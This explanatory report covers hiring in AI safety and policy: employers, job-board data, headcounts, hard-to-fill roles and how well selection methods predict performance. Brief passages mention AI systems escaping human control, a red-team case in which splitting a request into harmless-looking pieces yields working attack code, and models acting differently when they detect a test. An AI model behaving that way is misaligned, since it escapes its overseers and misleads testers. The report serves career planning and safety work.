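# Hiring for influential AI safety and policy jobs: career paths, shortages and pay

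## Which jobs are these, and who offers them?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, and both governments and companies hire for it. Definitions vary. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a job board, uses the term for any work that reduces catastrophic risk from AI, whether technical research or policy. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* describes dangers that include systems that pursue their own goals and escape human control, small groups that use AI to seize power, and easier access to biological weapons. But Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has called worries about extinction preposterous.

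Much of the technical work is finding out what a model can do before large numbers of people use it. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. To learn whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, for example, testers build a sealed copy of a computer network, give the model a target inside it, and record how many steps towards the target it completes without help. They can then compare the next model on the same test. A red team deliberately attacks or misuses a system, for example by looking for prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer. The two jobs overlap, and in small organisations the same people often do both.

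### The employers

Frontier AI companies, or labs, develop the most capable general models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies hire researchers to change how their models behave, red teamers to attack the models before release, and policy staff to write internal rules and deal with governments. They also need security engineers, partly because a thief who copied a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) could run the model without the company's safeguards.

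Governments have set up their own testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, dates from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In November 2026, AISI's *Careers* page was aimed at researchers, engineers, policy analysts and operators. It advertised access to several frontier models before release, which few employers outside the AI companies can offer.

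The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and is now CAISSI. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, whose page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. At the time of the 2025 renaming, MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* listed among its duties voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign AI systems. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the centre's scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the centre has a part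 in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

Neither AISI nor CAISI can forbid a release. Both lack direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), which also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding.

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do similar testing as private organisations. They need a developer's consent for early access to a model, and their credibility depends on being independent of that developer. Staff at policy think tanks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for Law and AI, work out what governments could require of AI developers, write reports and sample legal clauses, and brief officials. Legislatures employ advisers to members and committees. These advisers receive the think tanks' briefings and either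 turn proposals into statutory text or drop them. Other employers include universities, the foundations that fund much of the non-profit work, and the organisations that run fellowships. Fellowships are paid, fixed-term placements that train people and let potential employers observe them.

### What makes a post high-leverage

A high-leverage role is a job in which someone can affect far more than their own output by changing decisions, rules or other people's work. For example, a tester might discover, two weeks before a launch, that a new model will write working attack code if the user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. If the developer delays the release and fixes the fault, a fortnight's work by one person has changed a product that millions of people will use. Similarly, an adviser to a parliamentary committee might draft the clause that requires developers to report serious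 incidents. If the bill passes, every company within its scope has to comply for as long as the law stands.

The third, less visible case is the research manager, who plans, supports and supervises other people's research, often without leading it scientifically. If she manages ten researchers and each gets 15% more done because of her, she adds the output of one and a half researchers. If each gets only 5% more done, she adds the output of half a researcher, and if she is a capable researcher herself, she would have contributed more by continuing her own research. Outsiders can rarely measure how much difference a manager makes.

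These people are invented, but real people have had influence in similar ways. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI had found. 80,000 Hours says that SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, set off a wide public debate and probably introduced many policymakers to the subject. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, so any influence its drafters had came in a different way than they had planned.

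The influence of these jobs also depends on whether decision-makers listen. The American centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the model offline in mid-2026. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president and had little to do with the test results. The testers were skilled and had the access they needed, but they had no influence over the people who made the decision.

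Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened if someone else had taken the job. If the runner-up for a testing job would have caught the same flaw as the person hired, in the same week, then hiring that person made little difference, however much the finding mattered. A job can therefore be very influential even when a particular applicant has little reason to think that taking it will change anything.

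### The kinds of work, and who advertises for them

Research and engineering are the most familiar categories. Researchers design and interpret experiments, and engineers build the software the experiments run on. Information security protects models, data and networks from theft and sabotage. Policy is broader than its name suggests. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review compiled in spring 2026 from about three years of posts and documents on hiring, includes in this category legal and policy research, lobbying, compliance work and writing internal rules at AI companies.

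Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment and whatever else keeps an organisation running. According to the review, a good head of operations may allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. Field-builders enlarge or improve the field through fellowships, career advice or matching candidates with employers. People in both lines of work usually count as generalists, hired for operations, management, programme or organisation-building work rather than research.

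Grantmakers decide which projects get money. The review cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That averages at least several million dollars per person. The last group is leadership posts. Employers report that these are hard to fill, as are senior operations and grantmaking posts.

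The 80,000 Hours job board gives a rough picture of which skills employers want. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, it listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Overall, 43% of the postings were tagged research, 24.4% policy, 20.7% software engineering, 19.2% operations and 18.7% information security. The shares add up to more than 100% because a posting can have several tags. They vary widely between employers.

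| Employer | Postings | Most frequent skill tags |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |

Of the AI companies' 645 postings, 314 called for information security. That is nearly half of the companies' postings and 46% of all the security postings on the board. Anthropic accounted for 253 of the 645, but its mix of skills was close to that of the whole group, so it doesn't explain the high share of security postings.

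One employer, AISI, distorts the public-sector figures. It placed 215 of the 386 public-sector postings, and 54.4% of its postings had the research tag, compared with 39.1% for policy. Without AISI, the policy share of the remaining 171 postings rises to about 75%, and the software engineering share falls to under 12%. This suggests that programmers who want to work on AI safety in government have few places to apply other than AISI.

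Many employers want candidates with two skills. Almost half of the policy postings and almost half of the software engineering postings were also tagged as research.

The board had 349 postings for leaders, with titles such as head, director, chief or founder. Of these, 52.4% had the management tag, 35.5% operations and 33.8% policy. Only 8.6% were tagged for research skills. The operations figure is somewhat too high because 80,000 Hours filed strategy skills under the same tag until mid-2024. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the impression, without statistics to support it, that a significant share of the leaders of AI safety non-profits are or used to be researchers. That could be true even though few adverts for leaders have the research tag. An organisation that promotes a senior researcher to director has no reason to advertise the job, and a tag records only the main skills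 in an advert, not the technical knowledge an employer may take for granted.

These figures come from a single job board, whose staff choose postings they believe have high potential for impact and apply their own tags. The board leaves out closed hiring rounds, in which an employer approaches candidates privately, and employers probably fill senior posts this way more often than junior ones. A vacancy can appear twice, and one advert can cover several hires. The four groups in the table account for fewer than half of the 3,654 postings; the rest came from organisations, many of them small companies, that didn't fit cleanly into any group. The figures therefore measure advertised demand, not how many people hold such jobs or how long posts stayed empty.

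### How many people do this work

Nobody seems to have published a reliable headcount for 2026, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a headcount among the things the field ought to know about itself. The most detailed recent count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Its compiler listed 70 organisations in technical safety and 45 in policy, governance and advocacy, looked at their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The totals were 620 technical staff, excluding groups that had closed, and 489 non-technical staff. The entries show how small the employers are, with 31 technical staff at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

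The field has grown fast from a very low base. 80,000 Hours says a few dozen people worked in it full-time in 2017. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the organisation's estimate from 300 to 400. However, some of the later increase comes from better counting. The data behind the 2025 count include more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while the same compiler's earlier version had fewer than 50.

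The count of 1,100 is probably too low. It includes only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so 80,000 Hours prefers "a few thousand", though that estimate is a judgement and not based on an itemised list. The figures for AI companies suggest how much the total depends on the definition of a safety job. The 2025 count has 25 people at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 40 at Google DeepMind. Six months later, a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gave its own rough count. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports the number as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, with about 200 at OpenAI alone. OpenAI is very unlikely to have multiplied its safety staff by eight in half a year, so the two counts must use different definitions of a "safety" job. According to the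 summary, the column never defines the term.

Publication counts also point towards the larger figure. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified papers accepted at mainstream AI venues and three ethics venues, found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. One researcher may sign several papers, but this output would be hard to explain if only the 620 technical staff in the 2025 count were producing it. Many authors are presumably academics and company researchers whose employers no one would list as safety organisations.

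Even a few thousand is a small workforce. 80,000 Hours estimates that one environmental charity, The Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 1.6 million US job postings between January 2010 and February 2026 for developing AI, the technology these people test and try to govern.

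## Which posts are hardest to fill, and how good is the evidence?

Nobody publishes official statistics on AI safety vacancies. Most of what outsiders know about shortages comes from asking employers, and most of that information is in four publications.

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the employers using its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies, but most of the conversations were about technical work. The report summarises impressions and contains almost no counts.

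In the same year, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations that work on making advanced AI go well whom they expected to hire, how candidates could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. It published the answers in a newsletter as *Survey results*, without saying how many leaders gave each one. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications at organisations with fewer than 50 staff.

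The fourth publication, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviews earlier posts and documents on hiring and adds five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. Its author, Weronika Zurek, had been in the field for four months and warns that she may lack context.

| Source | Basis | Hardest people to find |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 23 interviews | Senior researchers who can supervise; policy specialists with government experience |
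| 80,000 Hours | Survey of 38 leaders | Chiefs of staff; people with policy experience; Mandarin speakers; European citizens who know AI |
| BlueDot | Talks with more than 10 hiring managers | People who can lead work independently and care about AI risk |
| *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* | Published material and five interviews | Senior researchers, research managers, senior operations staff, grantmakers |

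These lists overlap less than one might expect. Senior researchers top MATS's list but don't appear on the 80,000 Hours list, and 80,000 Hours tells readers they don't need ten years' experience or a niche skill set. The lists probably differ partly because MATS spoke mainly to people who run technical teams, while 80,000 Hours asked the heads of organisations about hires of every kind.

### Senior researchers

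MATS and BlueDot both heard complaints that too few candidates can start work without close supervision. BlueDot's examples of suitable experience for a research lead include taking a project from the first question to publication, recognised expertise and a strong professional network. According to MATS, the hardest skill to find is research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, plan projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

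The simplest reason for the shortage is that the field is young. So few people worked on AI safety in 2017 that hardly anyone now has nine years' experience in it. Employers can instead hire senior people from other fields, and BlueDot reports that they accept a strong record on similar projects. The shortage also limits junior hiring, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few people.

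### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS sorts researchers into three types, based on an earlier round of 31 anonymous interviews that yams, Jones and colleagues reported in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024).

An Iterator is a strong experimentalist who runs many experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next. A Connector links experiments to theory, and uses an original account of how AI systems work or might become dangerous to decide what is worth studying. An Amplifier can do useful research but is best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

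Suppose a team wants to know whether a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. An Iterator might run forty versions of the experiment in a month, changing the clues that reveal the test. A Connector might argue that the clues matter less than what the model has learnt about its developers, and design different experiments around that idea. An Amplifier might discover that another group is building the same test, persuade the teams to share it, and make sure the people deciding whether to release the model read the results.

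In early 2024, employers mainly wanted Iterators. Safety teams at AI companies had a long list of experiments to run, according to yams and colleagues, and small research groups also put Iterators first. Groups of 10 to 30 people wanted Amplifiers more, because by about 20 staff they needed help managing people and projects. Few employers wanted Connectors. A small group usually forms around one founder's idea and needs people to pursue it. One interviewee also complained that the field already had plenty of people with ideas, many of them not very good.

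In late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. If AI systems take over the daily work of writing code, running experiments and adjusting them, employers will have less need for people who are good at it, but they will still need someone to decide which experiments are worth running. Teichman said in a discussion below the report that AI companies continue to hire Iterators while admitting that AI will replace much of their work. The companies now look for Iterators with exceptional research taste, or for people who combine the two types.

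Employers also expected to want more Amplifiers, especially in policy, where someone has to turn technical findings into action. They generally thought demand for junior staff who carry out technical tasks would fall within two to five years. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS that their way of working had changed completely in three years. Senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they noticed badly designed code and sent it back, whereas junior engineers often accepted it and someone later had to rewrite it.

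These are forecasts, and there is little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need next. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not specifically assessed this, but his impression was that it had been broadly right.

The term "Connector" has also changed meaning. In 2024 it meant someone who connected theory with experiment, while the later report uses it for people who create new research paradigms. Far fewer people fit the later definition, and almost any employer would want one who did. Even in 2024, most employers would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. Some of the apparent rise in demand for Connectors may therefore reflect the new definition.

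### Research managers

A research manager is an Amplifier inside a research team. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, based on a conversation with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, gives two reasons for the shortage of research managers. The job calls for some knowledge of AI safety research, management experience and skill with people, and few candidates have all three. Those who know the research best usually want to do it themselves.

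Kidd also says that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. If he is right, many suitable people work outside the field, and employers' main difficulty is reaching them. In the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues similarly found that organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little or no background in AI safety, but that too few such people were arriving to meet demand.

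### Chiefs of staff, heads of operations and other leaders

A chief of staff works directly for the head of an organisation and deals with whatever that person has no time for, from recruitment to a failing project. 80,000 Hours says good ones are hard to find because the job requires a mix of skills, which it sums up as organisation-building.

Heads of operations are scarce for a similar reason. Employers want someone who has run an organisation and cares about AI risk, but according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the candidates they see are mostly junior people committed to the mission or experienced managers with no particular interest in it. The problem is smaller in finance and law, where an outsider can do the work without knowing much about AI, than in programme or talent management, where staff need to understand the field to make sensible decisions. There are also few training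 programmes for generalists.

Some people dispute the claim that suitable candidates don't exist. One reader of the review pointed out that the environmental movement alone has more than a century of experience in building organisations and recruiting supporters, and suggested that AI safety employers were looking in the wrong places. Zurek replied to a similar objection that such people exist but are scattered, with no professional community or standard job title through which an employer could find them. That would explain why employers struggle to find them, but it doesn't show a lack of talent.

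There is even less evidence on directors and founders. Kidd believes the technical side of the field lacks executives and that people who have managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference. Zurek has heard of several organisations that spent a long time looking for a leader, but found no systematic data. She suspects some vacancies go unnoticed because a researcher takes over out of a sense of duty. She also thinks the rewards are wrong, because leading an AI safety organisation brings more risk and responsibility than technical research, but often no more pay or status.

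### Information security specialists

AI security experts are clearly in demand, but it is less certain that there is a shortage of them. Nearly half of the AI companies' postings on the 80,000 Hours job board called for security skills, and respondents to a 2023 survey cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* often named security experts as particularly needed. Regulators and other public bodies want them too. A shortage is plausible because very few programmes train people for AI security.

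But a large number of adverts doesn't show that companies struggle to fill the posts, and security specialists are missing from the lists of scarce candidates that MATS, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot published after talking to employers. Future demand is also uncertain. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, which could increase the need for people who defend systems or let fewer people do the same work. Zurek says she would welcome a good forecast of which will happen.

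### Government experience, languages and citizenship

Policy employers told MATS that they most lacked people who combine serious policy knowledge with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make regulations. They can learn the formal structure by reading, but it mostly takes working in or near government to learn to judge political timing, work with opponents and accept partial wins. Few people who spent their twenties training models have also done that.

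80,000 Hours reports that one to three years of general policy work is plenty of government experience, and counts legal work and contributions to public consultations towards it. BlueDot expects more of a policy lead, who has worked directly with government, has a strong network there and has a record of turning technical research into clear briefings. The two accounts are compatible if the first describes someone joining a policy team and the second someone running it. If so, the shortage of junior policy staff could end fairly quickly, while experienced political operators would remain scarce for years.

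The claims about Mandarin speakers and European citizens come only from the 80,000 Hours survey, which doesn't explain either. For Mandarin, a likely reason is that policy work increasingly involves China. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists knowledge of the Chinese AI industry among the expertise policy employers look for, and someone who can't read Chinese has to rely on translations and other people's summaries.

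Some public institutions hire only nationals or people with a security clearance, and work on EU policy tends to require living in Brussels. An American who knows AI well may therefore be ineligible for a post that an equally good Belgian could take. European citizens who understand AI risk are scarce, but an employer can teach a Belgian lawyer about AI far more easily than it can get an American engineer Belgian citizenship.

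### Grantmakers

The most specific claims and the sharpest argument are about the shortage of grantmakers. Julian Hazell roughly estimates that there are 30 to 60 worldwide, and the money they handle is growing fast. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient Giving spent more than $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Donations from staff at AI companies could add billions a year, and 80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens more grantmakers.

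Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, describes the shortage of grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He writes that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people per round than it planned to, and that in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. He says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if a strong candidate declines the job, the money usually isn't granted for another year. This evidence is more useful than most of the evidence on other posts because it reports what happened when an employer tried to hire, though Muehlhauser doesn't say how many places stayed empty.

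Part of the need comes from a change in how Coefficient makes grants. Its grantmakers increasingly decide what the field lacks, find someone to start it and help the new organisation through its first months, rather than waiting for proposals and choosing among them. This takes far more staff time for each dollar spent, and Coefficient has closed a call for proposals to free people for it.

Suitable grantmakers are rare because the job requires judging both a plan and the people who will carry it out. Funders are very selective about whom they trust with millions of dollars, and there is hardly any formal training. 80,000 Hours adds that much of the work is confidential, so grantmakers get little public credit and may find it hard to show another employer what they have done.

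Readers of Muehlhauser's post questioned whether the shortage was real. One had understood from Hazell that funders wanted people with six or more years of experience, and complained that such appeals led thousands of able people to apply for jobs they would never get. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university, but could make only so many such hires before it needed more managers. Hazell then explained that he didn't think grantmakers had to be senior, only that senior people were the tighter constraint.

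Another reader estimated the workload of grantmakers. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 are grantmakers, there are 28 workers for each grantmaker, or roughly three organisations of ten people. That workload seems manageable, especially as many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the total was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong measure. Much of her team's work goes into bringing new people and projects into the field, so the relevant number is how many people could be doing useful work if someone found and funded them. This is a good answer, but it makes the shortage almost impossible to measure, because nobody can count projects that don't exist yet.

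A third reader asked why Coefficient didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly. The critics have a point here. Coefficient is short of staff for the careful way it has chosen to work, but a funder willing to make quicker decisions could spend the same money with fewer people.

### Who is reporting the shortages

Most of the organisations that report shortages have something to gain from doing so. MATS runs a fellowship and used its report to ask for donations. BlueDot ends its article by recommending its own course as the first step into the field. 80,000 Hours used its newsletter to send readers to its own job board. Coefficient Giving was advertising its own vacancies, and it funds both MATS and 80,000 Hours.

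Organizations with a stake in the answer can still be right, and some have published findings that are inconvenient for them. MATS reports that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision, and that employers expect to need fewer junior technical staff. Neither finding helps promote a fellowship, so both deserve some extra trust. BlueDot's statement that a lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable newcomers deserves less trust, because BlueDot teaches that context.

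The sources are also less independent than they look. Zurek points out that her review depends heavily on Coefficient's staff for grantmaking and on Kidd and MATS for everything else. The 80,000 Hours article on overlooked roles is also based on a conversation with Kidd. Three sources that report a shortage of research managers may therefore all reflect one organisation's view. The surveys may also share respondents, because in a field of a few thousand people, anyone asking about hiring is likely to contact the leaders of well-known organisations.

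The evidence is weakest for policy jobs. MATS warns that its policy findings are based on fewer interviews. Zurek found almost no public information on what policy organisations need, and the fullest account she found is from 2023. Yet about a quarter of the job board's postings were for policy work.

### How long posts stay open

A more direct test would be to record when an employer advertises a post and when someone accepts it. None of the four main publications does this. The closest is a self-published draft by Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for technical AI work and collects listings every day from the career pages of 94 companies. Because he keeps the listings after they disappear, he could calculate how long 500 of them had stayed up.

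The median job post stayed up for 46 days. A quarter closed within 19 days, and another quarter stayed up for more than 110. The median was 19 days for post-training (adjusting a model after its initial training), 41 for alignment and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), 47 for evaluations, and 52 for red teaming and safeguards. Safety posts therefore stayed up for more than twice as long as post-training posts, which fits the idea that they are harder to fill.

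This is weak support, though, because a listing may vanish when the company cancels the job rather than fills it, and a company may leave one advert up while it hires several people. The longest median, 74 days, was for human data and annotation, where people label examples or rate a model's answers. That seems more likely to reflect continuous recruitment than a lack of candidates. The sample also leaves out listings that were still open when Hannay did the calculation, and those probably include more than their share of the hardest posts to fill. Without a similar figure for ordinary software jobs, it is hard to say whether 46 days is long.

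Hannay's figures cover companies and technical work, not grantmakers, government advisers or heads of operations at non-profits. Employers may have better data of their own. The duties in MATS's job advert *Recruiting Lead* include reporting regularly on time-to-hire and on how many applicants get through each stage. If a dozen employers published those two numbers for each type of post, outsiders could compare the shortages directly.

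## Why do posts stay open when hundreds of people apply?

In February 2026, Nick (2026) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why good applicants keep getting rejected if the world's most pressing problems need more people. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many AI safety organisations grew out of it. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick wrote that every new job on the 80,000 Hours job board seems to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials. He asked why employers don't create more jobs if their work is so urgent and many of them have money. He was writing about all the causes 80,000 Hours promotes, but the argument also applies to AI safety.

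Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, gave two reasons. Applicants with great credentials often lack the particular skills a post requires, or the knowledge of the field that insiders call "context". And an organisation with plenty of work to do may have no managers free to take on more staff.

Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever can start producing soonest, and so will turn away people who would be good after a few months' training. He said technology companies needed staff badly enough during the pandemic to train imperfect candidates. If managers are the scarce resource, funders should pay for managers and training. Many technology companies laid people off in 2022 and 2023, which weakens the comparison, but his point about managers is good.

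Employers report large numbers of applicants. In the discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a staff member at 80,000 Hours said that around 500 people had applied for an adviser's job there, the most for any of its posts. The same person suspected that many other posts on the job board got few or no applications from forum readers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on anecdotes, that many generalist openings attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. It also reports that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants and still leave places empty.

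Counting applications exaggerates the supply of candidates, because the same people apply to many posts. Suppose 500 people want to work in the field and all of them apply for all 40 posts advertised in a year (these numbers are invented). Each post therefore attracts 500 applications. But if only 15 of the 500 can do the work without close supervision, and employers will accept nobody else, at least 25 posts stay empty. Applicants are right that more than 12 people are competing for each job, and employers are also right that there is fewer than one suitable person for every two jobs.

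Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on Nick's post, compared 80,000 Hours' advertising of the field to a restaurant that promotes its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. He didn't mind the advertising as long as it was honest about how many jobs there were. 80,000 Hours had admitted in an earlier article, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, that the term, which it had promoted since 2015, was causing confusion and that this was partly its own fault. Ula Zarosa, who has worked for several charities in the movement, doubted that a more precise message was possible without putting off the few people employers really want.

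### The supervision bottleneck

A junior researcher needs someone to judge whether a question is worth asking, notice when an experiment can't answer it, and read drafts. According to MATS, a senior researcher can do this for only a limited number of people before the quality of supervision falls. An organisation with enough money to hire ten more juniors may therefore be able to supervise only two. New juniors also take time away from the seniors' research immediately, while the benefits come later and may go to another employer if the junior leaves.

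Employers therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute from the start. Most of these people have already been supervised elsewhere. An employer that hires only them gets its work done but trains nobody who could supervise the next group.

MATS gives no figure for how many juniors one senior can supervise, so the numbers here are only illustrative. In this illustration, ten seniors can each supervise three juniors. After five years, half the juniors become seniors and the other half leave. No seniors leave. The ten seniors take on 30 juniors in the first year and have no room for more until the sixth, when 15 of those juniors have become seniors. The 25 seniors can then supervise 75 juniors.

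That is growth of about 20% a year, which would be fast for most professions. But if 500 people tried to enter the field each year, 2,500 would have competed for the first 30 places.

| Illustrative case | Junior places at the start | Seniors after five years | Junior places after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seniors, three juniors each | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| Four of the ten seniors leave before hiring anyone | 18 | 15 | 45 |
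| Ten seniors, four juniors each | 40 | 30 | 120 |

Small early changes in supervision make a large difference to the number of junior places later. If four of the seniors take jobs in which they supervise nobody, the field has 30 fewer junior places five years later. If research managers take over enough of the planning and routine meetings for each senior to supervise four juniors instead of three, the field has 45 more places. This supports Nick's proposal to spend money on managers, provided that organisations can find them.

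Besides limits on supervision, MATS also found larger organisations that clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't hire because of internal headcount caps.

This seems to leave few posts for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open posts in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four posts, were open to beginners, meaning that the title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the advert asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had an explicitly senior title.

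This is a small sample from a single day, and it includes only organisations whose listings a computer program can read. Most of the remaining titles did not indicate seniority, so some of those posts may have been open to beginners too. Only 11 adverts specified a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. A one-day count is also more likely to include a post that stays open for months than one that closes within a week, so if senior posts take longer to fill, they will look more common than they are. But employers fill many senior posts without advertising them, which makes those posts look less common.

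### How employers choose

Employers with hundreds of applications and little time rely on people they trust. MATS found that the strongest signal was having worked with the candidate, or hearing from a respected colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references tell employers little because professors so often call their students brilliant. Employers learn more when a researcher who has supervised twenty juniors says that a candidate was among the best three.

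Employers can also set a work test, a short task similar to the job. A candidate for a policy post might have two hours to turn a technical paper into a one-page brief for a minister. In a paid trial, the candidate joins the team for days or weeks. Some organisations suggested four-week trials to MATS. These would let them screen four to five times as many people, though the candidates would produce less research. Four weeks may be enough to show whether someone works well with a particular team, but even a three-month fellowship often doesn't show who can work independently.

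Fellowships let employers judge candidates on several months of work. A fellow works with a mentor who may be hiring or know someone who is, and can leave with a reference that employers trust. If a foundation pays for the fellowship, the employer spends little to learn how good the fellow's work is.

Other employers hold closed rounds instead of open ones. One participant in the discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* asked why an organisation should run a full hiring round if people it trusts already recommend someone competent and experienced. For a senior post, an employer may also pay a headhunter to contact people who aren't looking for work. Both methods save time, but the employer doesn't find out who else would have applied.

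### How well these methods predict performance

Psychologists measure how well a selection method works by comparing candidates' scores with later ratings of their work. The correlation between the two, called validity, is 0 if the scores don't predict performance at all and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that the usual methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had believed.

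*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a second article by the same team, compares its revised figures with those of an influential 1998 review. The last column of the table converts the revised figures into odds, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by the same standard.

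| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher scorer of two candidates is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

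Much of the revision comes from a statistical adjustment. Most studies test people who already have the job. If the employer chose them partly for their test scores, the low scorers are missing and the correlation among the rest is too low, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues showed that earlier reviews took the size of this adjustment from studies of applicants, where the effect can be large, and applied it to all studies. But about 80% of the studies tested current employees, among whom the effect is usually small.

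Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that employers select for ability through degrees and interviews even when they don't test it, so studies of current employees need the adjustment too. He also points out that ability tests predict performance better in complex jobs, which the revised figures don't take into account. He adds that the estimate for structured interviews comes from 105 studies, compared with 884 for ability tests. Oh, Le and Roth also defend the adjustment. Sackett's team replies in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it supports adjusting the figures when the necessary information is available, but that studies often don't report how the employer chose its staff.

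AI safety research is complex work, so if Kulikowski is right, ability tests may be more useful for it than the table suggests. The advantage of structured over unstructured interviews doesn't depend on this dispute, because the 1998 review found it too. But writing down a list of questions doesn't guarantee the average validity of 0.42. The middle 80% of estimates run from 0.18 to 0.66, so about a tenth of structured interviews are no better than the average unstructured one. Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues calculated a validity of 0.61 for a weighted combination of six.

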